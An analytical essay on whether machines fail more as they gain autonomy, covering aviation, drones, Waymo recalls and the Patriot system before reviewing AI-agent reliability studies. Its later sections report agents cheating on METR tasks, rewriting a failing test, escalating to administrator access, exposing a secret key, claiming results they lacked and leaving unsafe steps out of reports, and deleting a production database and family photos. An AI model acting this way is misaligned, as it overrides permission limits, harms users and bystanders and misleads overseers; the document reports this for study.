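The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents that could not be predicted from any single component's failure rate. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have little chance to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Operators then cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much.

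An agent that can change a live system directly is complex and tightly coupled. If it works on a copy and its changes take effect a day later, it is just as complex but much more loosely coupled. Perrow's account is therefore a stronger argument for restricting an agent's access than for restricting its reasoning. The account is also hard to test, because calling accidents "inevitable" doesn't specify how often they will happen, and without an agreed measure of complexity or coupling, it is easy to find both in a system after it has failed. Other researchers have pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to have both properties but have remarkably few serious accidents.

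Perrow also thought that safety devices could cause accidents by making a system more complex. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, applies a similar argument to AI agents. The article responds to a proposal that agents should handle alarms first and call in a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but if an incident is too complicated for the agents, their attempts to repair the system could make it worse before any person gets involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

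This is a forecast about severity more than frequency. The agents could reduce the number of incidents and still make the worst one worse, like the hypothetical agent that failed on fewer changes than a script but deleted a database. Hochstein supports the forecast with past disasters in which complex control systems behaved unexpectedly, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These cases show that protective automation can cause harm, but not that it does so on balance. When automation handles the ordinary faults, people hear mainly about the incidents in which it failed, and nobody records the accidents it prevented.

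### When the simple machine is riskier

Hochstein accepts that controlling a varied system requires a complex controller. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. If every disturbance needs its own response, a controller must have at least as many responses as there are disturbances. A controller with two responses can deal with at most two of eight such disturbances, however reliable its parts are.

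The press guard needs only one response because stopping the press is safe whether the light curtain detects a finger, a sleeve or a broom handle. A simple machine can be very safe when one action is right in every emergency. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe stop, and switching off a hospital's computers to contain a fault could hurt patients.

When no single response suits every situation, whether a script or an agent is better depends on how often unforeseen cases occur. Suppose a script fails on 0.1% of the cases its author foresaw and on every case its author didn't, while an agent fails on 1% of both kinds. They fail equally often when about 0.9% of cases are unforeseen. The script fails about five times as often as the agent if 5% of cases are unforeseen, but the agent fails about five times as often as the script if only 0.1% are unforeseen.

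Littlewood and Strigini have doubts about complex software, but they give two examples in which it may reduce risk. Human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could be an improvement, and it might also operate where no surgeon can. Military equipment needs sophisticated technology to protect its crew from the enemy, even though a simpler and more conservative design would be less likely to break down. Littlewood and Strigini add that every application requires some complexity. A system that performs the same functions purely in hardware may be just as hard to validate.

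Ashby's law sets the minimum number of responses a controller needs, but having enough responses doesn't ensure that it will choose the right one. Extra responses can also be harmful. An agent that fixes bugs needs many ways to edit code, but it very rarely needs to delete a database.

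## Have physical machines failed more as they gained autonomy?

Aircraft and cars now do much of what pilots and drivers used to do, and their accident records give some idea of whether this has made them more dangerous. Each comparison depends on which groups are compared, what else differed between them, and their exposure, meaning the number of flights, hours or miles in which an accident could have happened.

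### Airliners

Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides commercial jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages, and a fatal accident is one that kills or seriously injures someone.

| Generation | In service from | Main cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (in 1981) |
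| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (in 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (in 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with automatic limits | 0.04 (in 2025) |

The rates for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when crew training and navigation aids were also worse, so the fall since then can't all be attributed to changes in the cockpit. But generations 3 and 4 were both flying in the ten years to 2025, and generation 4 had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight as generation 3.

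In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers also block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Generation 4 aircraft, which have this protection, have made more than 293 million flights. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the protection has helped make fatal accidents from loss of control in flight 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3. This fall is better evidence for the technology than the overall accident rate, because the limits exist to prevent loss of control. Better airlines or crews would probably have reduced every kind of accident by a similar amount, but the rate of aircraft running off the runway fell by only 60%.

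Airbus has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Airbus also left out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would change the generation 4 rate only slightly. Airbus counts accidents rather than deaths, so its rates don't show whether accidents have become more or less severe.

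All these aircraft had pilots on board, and the limits that protect the newest ones are fixed rules. The record therefore shows what happened when designers gave pilots better automatic machines, but it provides little evidence about machines that reason.

### Drones that land themselves

Some military drones land automatically, while others need a pilot to land them. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) sorted US military drone accidents by cause for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Human factors were involved in 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the aircraft. The Army's Shadow, which lands itself, had the lowest share. A pilot standing near the runway landed the Army's Hunter by remote control, and many of the Hunter's human-factors accidents happened during landing.

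Aircraft with a smaller share of accidents caused by human error can still have more accidents overall. The US Defense Department's 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft listed 191 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the Shadow, 47 for the Hunter and 20 for the Air Force's Predator, which a pilot landed from a ground station. The Shadow, the only one of the three that landed itself, had about four times the Hunter's accident rate and more than nine times the Predator's.

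The Shadow was also a smaller and cheaper aircraft, and Williams found that mechanical and electrical failures caused more accidents than human error on most of the drones. Its flights were shorter, so it made more landings per flight hour, and counting accidents per landing would narrow the gap. Automatic landing probably removed one kind of accident, but measuring its effect on the total would require comparing the same drone with and without it.

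### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars plan their own path through traffic, so they are closer to reasoning machines than an airliner's automatic limits are. Their task is still much narrower than a coding agent's.

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The study compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with 222 billion driven by people, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles. Their crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix,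 35% below it in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% above it in Austin.

The main confounder is a difference in reporting. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only the 22% of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The human figures include only crashes that people actually reported, so this method probably understates Waymo's advantage, unless the researchers discarded too many of Waymo's crashes.

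Waymo's own researchers have made larger comparisons. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles and found the largest reduction, relative to human drivers, in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of about 58).

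The human benchmark covers surface streets in the same cities and is adjusted for the districts where Waymo drives most, but not for time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which is reasonable if driverless cars replace driving in general. But a passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi would want a comparison with taxi drivers, and Waymo knows of no public data that would allow one.

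Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. The absence of a driver does spare people from injury, but it is not evidence that the software drives well.

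Even 271 million miles is a short distance for measuring death rates. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the same kind of calculation as for aircraft systems, they found that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Deaths in crashes caused by other drivers would count too.

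One company's good record is weak evidence that other cars with the same degree of autonomy are safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system that also aims to drive without supervision. In simulation and on a test track, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and it had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested.

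### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Driverless cars can also make serious mistakes without crashing. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. The software was meant to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then classify itself as being in the way, and the filing says it then "reasoned that it should proceed".

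Each aim was sensible on its own, but the software sometimes prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, usually because they are impatient or not paying attention. This happens tens of millions of times a year in the United States, according to surveys of bus drivers. In Waymo's case, a software update gave all 3,067 recalled cars the same fault. Waymo finished replacing the software eight weeks after the first known incident. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

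*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a machine's "damage potential" as the harm it can do before somebody corrects it, which depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. Scharre also warns that many copies of a machine can fail in the same way at once. Something similar happened on 18 May 2026, when seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

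One update can correct a shared fault in every car, but Waymo's updates did not end its closed-lane incidents or its school-bus violations. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo resumed freeway driving in late June, then recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. California then banned its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that federal regulators are asking why most of the school-bus violations they know of came after the update meant to prevent them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating cases from January 2026 in Austin. Correcting a mistake in a press guard normally ends the failures it causes,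 but in these cars several different causes may lead to the same behaviour.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another case, in which an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road but wrongly "proceeded at reduced speed". As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The incidents are compatible with Waymo's low crash rate, especially since the human benchmark for that rate excludes freeways.

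### The 737 MAX and the Patriot missile

The function behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was far simpler than a driverless car. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

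MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so this was mainly a specification fault. The original design could move the stabiliser on the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time and needed a second signal, high g-force, before acting. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second signal. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing had given it more authority, but its decision was still about as simple as the press guard's. The guard can safely act on a single signal because stopping the press does no harm, but pushing an aircraft's nose down near the ground can be fatal.

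Boeing expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement and switch off the motor that drove the stabiliser. It hadn't told them that MCAS existed, and the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely.

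Airbus counts the 737 MAX in generation 3, which made about 14 million flights in 2025. At that pace, a rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights would mean about 20 in ten years. The two MAX crashes are about a tenth of that total, too few to explain the gap between generations 3 and 4.

The Patriot air-defence system also follows fixed rules, but it can identify a target and fire on it with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working.

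The Defense Science Board's 2005 review of Patriot found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. That suits the heavy missile attacks its designers had planned for, when people may be too slow to respond. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. An error rate low enough for a heavy missile attack could therefore be dangerous in Iraq, where friendly flights far outnumbered missiles.

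Scharre argues that a weapon that needs a person's approval for each engagement has a natural fail-safe. The crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, but they had poor communications with other units and little information besides the software's classification, so their approval was a weak check on it.

### Is partial autonomy the most dangerous kind?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a human standing by to take over may help less than designers expect. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with the hardest cases. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system, but even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has to take over is likely to be out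 of practice, and the situation is likely to be unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Air France flight 447 fits this description. In June 2009 the plane, a generation 4 Airbus A330, was over the Atlantic when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected and some of the automatic limits stopped working. The false speed readings lasted less than a minute, but the pilots pulled the nose up, stalled the plane and did not recognise the stall. The plane hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

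These ironies suggest that risk might be highest at intermediate levels of autonomy, where the machine does enough to make people inattentive but still needs them to step in. That depends on how quickly people get worse as autonomy increases. Suppose a driver mishandles 20 of 1,000 hazards, or 2%. If a system handles half the hazards perfectly, the driver faces the other 500, and total failures rise if the driver mishandles more than 4% of them. If the system handles 90%, failures rise only if the driver mishandles more than 20% of the remaining 100. If it handles 99%, only ten hazards remain, so failures fall even if the driver mishandles all of them.

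Real systems also make mistakes in the cases they are meant to handle, and the cases they leave to people are harder than average. Cars with partial automation, which steer and brake while the driver supervises, are probably the best place to look for the effect. IIHS says that monotony wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, the safety driver was not watching the road. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but that is a weaker finding than evidence that it increases danger, so it doesn't show a peak.

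*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked automation by how much of a task it did, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people generally performed better and had less work as long as the system worked. When it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

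This is good evidence for Bainbridge's argument, but it doesn't establish that total risk is highest at intermediate levels of autonomy. The experiments measured how people coped after a failure, while total risk also depends on how rarely failures happen. They also provide little evidence about a machine with no person ready to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) also questioned how far the pattern extends beyond the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that it did not appear when professional operators worked in a realistic nuclear plant simulator.

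### Simpler machines doing the same job

To find out whether autonomy itself adds risk, researchers would need to compare an autonomous machine with a simpler one doing the same job. The nearest large comparison is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in that study had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general. Against the latest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

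These figures imply that the latest human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. Simple automation and newer cars together were associated with a modest improvement, and full autonomy with a much larger one. The comparison is still between a machine and a person with automatic help. People who buy new cars may also drive differently, and Waymo chooses where and in what weather its cars operate.

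Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision with the one in front is imminent, allows a rougher comparison of how often cars hit the vehicle ahead. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) found that cars with a warning and automatic braking did this about 50% less often than similar cars without them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. The two baselines differ, and emergency braking acts only after a driver has failed to, whereas Waymo's software also chooses the car's speed and following distance. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a more autonomous machine must be more dangerous.

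It may not be possible to compare a machine that reasons with one that follows fixed responses across the whole job of driving a taxi, because no fixed list of responses could get a taxi through San Francisco. Engineers have run simple driverless trains for decades, but on tracks closed to other traffic, which removes most of the situations that a driverless taxi has to reason about. The record is good evidence that a well-built autonomous machine can fail less often than people at a narrow task, but we can't tell from it how much is due to the machine's reasoning and how much to its sensors, its constant attention and the limits its operator sets.

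## Do AI systems fail more when they reason longer and act alone?

Researchers can give a language model the same task repeatedly, record how long it reasons and vary how much it does without help. These experiments separate effects that are mixed together in accident records, since a taxi company can't send a driverless car through the same traffic repeatedly and change only how much it reasons. However, most of the experiments measure errors on test tasks, not harm.

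### Longer reasoning

Most recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how a model's errors change as this reasoning gets longer. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error from mistakes the model repeats on every attempt, and variance is error from differences between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance.

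Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks many times, and each fails 10% of the time. The first agent always fails the same task and always passes the other nine, so its error-incoherence is zero. The second fails each task on one attempt in ten, so its error-incoherence is 90%. Retrying would fix most of the second agent's failures but none of the first's.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, answering questions about AI safety, and fixing real software bugs, with tests to check each fix. When the researchers grouped questions by reasoning length or number of actions, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions.

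This finding concerns error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise even as failures become rarer. A model with an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 25%. A better model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 60%, even though its total error and its variance are both lower.

Models also reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with above-median and below-median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The difficulty of the question therefore can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason longer on attempts where it has already gone wrong, and some wrong answers may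 need a long argument to look plausible.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, raised accuracy on the science questions and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question (ensembling) also helped. In a test with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For the model with an error of 0.10, averaging six answers would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and the total error to 0.05, so its error-incoherence would fall to 20%. Ensembling seldom works for actions, because an agent usually can't undo what it did and try again.

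The best-known criticism concerns model size. Hägele and colleagues reported that larger models are sometimes more incoherent, although in the Qwen3 family this happened only on the hardest questions and the trend was noisy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, objects that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. For example, as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger, their incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions. The post accepts the finding about reasoning length but argues that readers will think "incoherent" means unable to carry out a plan. One of the researchers conceded in reply that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and the revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

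Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. One type of question mentioned an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability, and asked how many fruits there were. With more reasoning, Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distraction but relied too heavily on how the problem was framed. The tasks were designed to expose such failures, so the results don't show how common they are.

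Reasoning seems to make newer models more reliable on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to mid-2026 and found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

### Longer tasks

The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon is not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully.

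GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that relays METR's results. The two figures allow a rough test of the constant failure rate that Ord proposed and has since abandoned. If T is the 50% horizon, a constant rate gives:

chance of completing a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

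80% horizon = T × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.32 × 137 minutes ≈ 44 minutes

GPT-5 fell well short of 44 minutes, so it failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts. The difference matters most when a user needs high reliability. A constant rate would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about two minutes, but fitting METR's type of curve through the two measured points gives about 29 seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

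METR's repeated runs suggest that a constant rate fits badly because the outcome depends heavily on the particular task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 passed the mixed tasks half the time, one task from each third would produce 1.5 failures on average, with a variance of 0.25. The error-incoherence would be 0.25 ÷ 1.5, or about 17%, so most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks would recur if it tried the tasks again.

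Newer models fail less on tasks of any given length. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

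Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the update's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite used at that time took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same page reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tried to measure its horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

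Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents do best when a computer can check the result. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

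OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October its unaided agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. A system with a time horizon of a working week should do much better than 46% on tasks of two to four hours. One likely reason for the gap is that most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

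Time horizons can't show whether agents fail more often than people. METR generally bases a task's length on successful human attempts, so the measure leaves out human failures.

### Doing the same task again

A company that leaves an agent unsupervised needs to know whether it will behave the same way from one day to the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, altered data formats and made some tools fail. They then computed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

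Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. If its attempts are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. One success may be enough for a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but an airline whose agent issues refunds unattended needs every attempt to succeed.

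Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever possible. Agents took similar kinds of action on each run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

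The safety results were better. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, and most of the breaches were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe behind good results on everything else.

Part of the agents' apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark's specification. Earlier research had found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. On the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly and the agents' confidence matched their results more closely, but their consistency did not reliably improve. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, so its findings may not generalize to other agents.

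### Recovering from ordinary errors

Most of the models in that study coped well when a tool failed. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, studied how agents try to get past such obstacles. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or downloading data. They didn't try to trick the agents, but they arranged for something ordinary to go wrong. A file was missing, a web page returned an error, or the agent lacked permission to open something.

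In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with such an error (65%), the agent took at least one action that the researchers classed as unsafe at medium or high severity. These actions included searching through unrelated files, getting around an access restriction, contacting strangers and claiming a result the agent didn't have. The agent left about half of them out of its final report to the user. In 406 successful runs without errors, the researchers found one medium-severity action and none of high severity.

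In one run, an agent could not open a file because it lacked permission. It searched the computer, discovered from a log that it could run commands as an administrator, and did so to print every setting in its environment. The printout contained the secret value it was looking for, but also the researchers' OpenAI access key. The agent never asked the user whether it should take these steps.

Unsafe runs took more steps than safe runs that had the same kinds of error. But increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort did not reduce the number of unsafe runs. Five of the 13 unsafe behaviours, including searching outside the task and getting around access restrictions, became more common with each more capable OpenAI model tested. This comparison rests on few runs, but the pattern is plausible because a model needs some skill to get around a restriction.

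Unsafe behaviour occurred in 65% of the runs that had an error, not 65% of all tasks. If one task in 100 had an error of this kind, about 0.65% of tasks would involve unsafe behaviour. The researchers gave several of the agents full access to the computer. A language model classified the behaviour, and human experts agreed with its categories in 96.5% of the cases they checked. The researchers didn't observe people doing the same jobs. A conscientious human assistant who couldn't find a file on somebody's website might also look for an archived copy or write to the owner, so some of the behaviour may be unwelcome but not particular to machines.

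Together with Rabanser and colleagues' results, these findings complicate the idea of robustness. An agent that always finds another route scores well when testers check only whether it completed the task, but its persistence becomes dangerous when that route crosses a boundary nobody thought to state. Stopping agents after a set number of steps would prevent some of the unsafe behaviour, but Jha and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that it made the agents much less useful.

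### The same software issues with and without a fixed sequence

To isolate the effect of letting a model choose its own steps, researchers need to hold the model and the tasks constant. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by comparing three tools that used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same 500 software issues. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, writing a repair and checking it. In the other two tools, the model decides what to do next after seeing each result.

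| Tool | Who sets the sequence of steps | Issues solved | Issues needing changes to several files solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The model | 53.0% | 25.3% |
| Agentless | The tool's makers | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| Tools + Claude | The model | 49.0% | 11.3% |

The fixed pipeline failed more often than one agent and less often than the other. Letting a tool choose its own steps therefore made little difference to how often it failed, at least with this model, and the details of each tool's design mattered at least as much.

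The agents and the pipeline failed in different ways. In a sample of 150 issues, about half of the pipeline's failures involved looking in the wrong part of the code. The agents had more trouble later, when they tested a repair and tried to improve it. They repeated nearly identical edits, forgot what they had already changed or misread test results. In one case, an agent rewrote a test that its repair had failed. The pipeline doesn't repeatedly revise its repairs, so it can't fail in these ways.

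Agents also ran longer when they failed. OpenHands finished 80% of its successful attempts within 25 rounds of action and feedback, but needed 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed ones. A limit on rounds would save money and lose few solved issues. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a second agent to review the first one's work, which solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to solve.

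All three tools depend on a language model whose output nobody set in advance, so even Agentless is not automatic in the way a press guard is. The benchmark also measures only whether a repair passes the tests, so an agent that failed harmlessly would get the same score as one that damaged something while failing.

### What changes in real incidents

Evidence of harm has to come from incident records. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents, 453 at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy. They sorted the failures into 12 types, such as crossing the boundary of a task or leaving the user unable to intervene, and found all 12 at both levels. They note that this is partly because they built the classification from incidents at both levels.

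These counts don't show that low autonomy is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many times people used systems at each level. High autonomy would have about half the incident rate of low autonomy if both were used equally often, but more than five times the rate if there were ten low-autonomy uses for every high-autonomy one. The incidents also come from two public databases that depend largely on press coverage, and journalists are more likely to report a deleted database than a slightly wrong answer. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts.

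They do find that failures take a different form as autonomy increases. At low autonomy, harm usually results from a person acting on the output. At high autonomy, the agent's actions can harm people who have never used it. One agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place. Another wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

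The user also sees less when a system acts alone. One user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop could not tell which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. In another incident, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in roughly nine seconds. Of the 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved a system acting with high autonomy.

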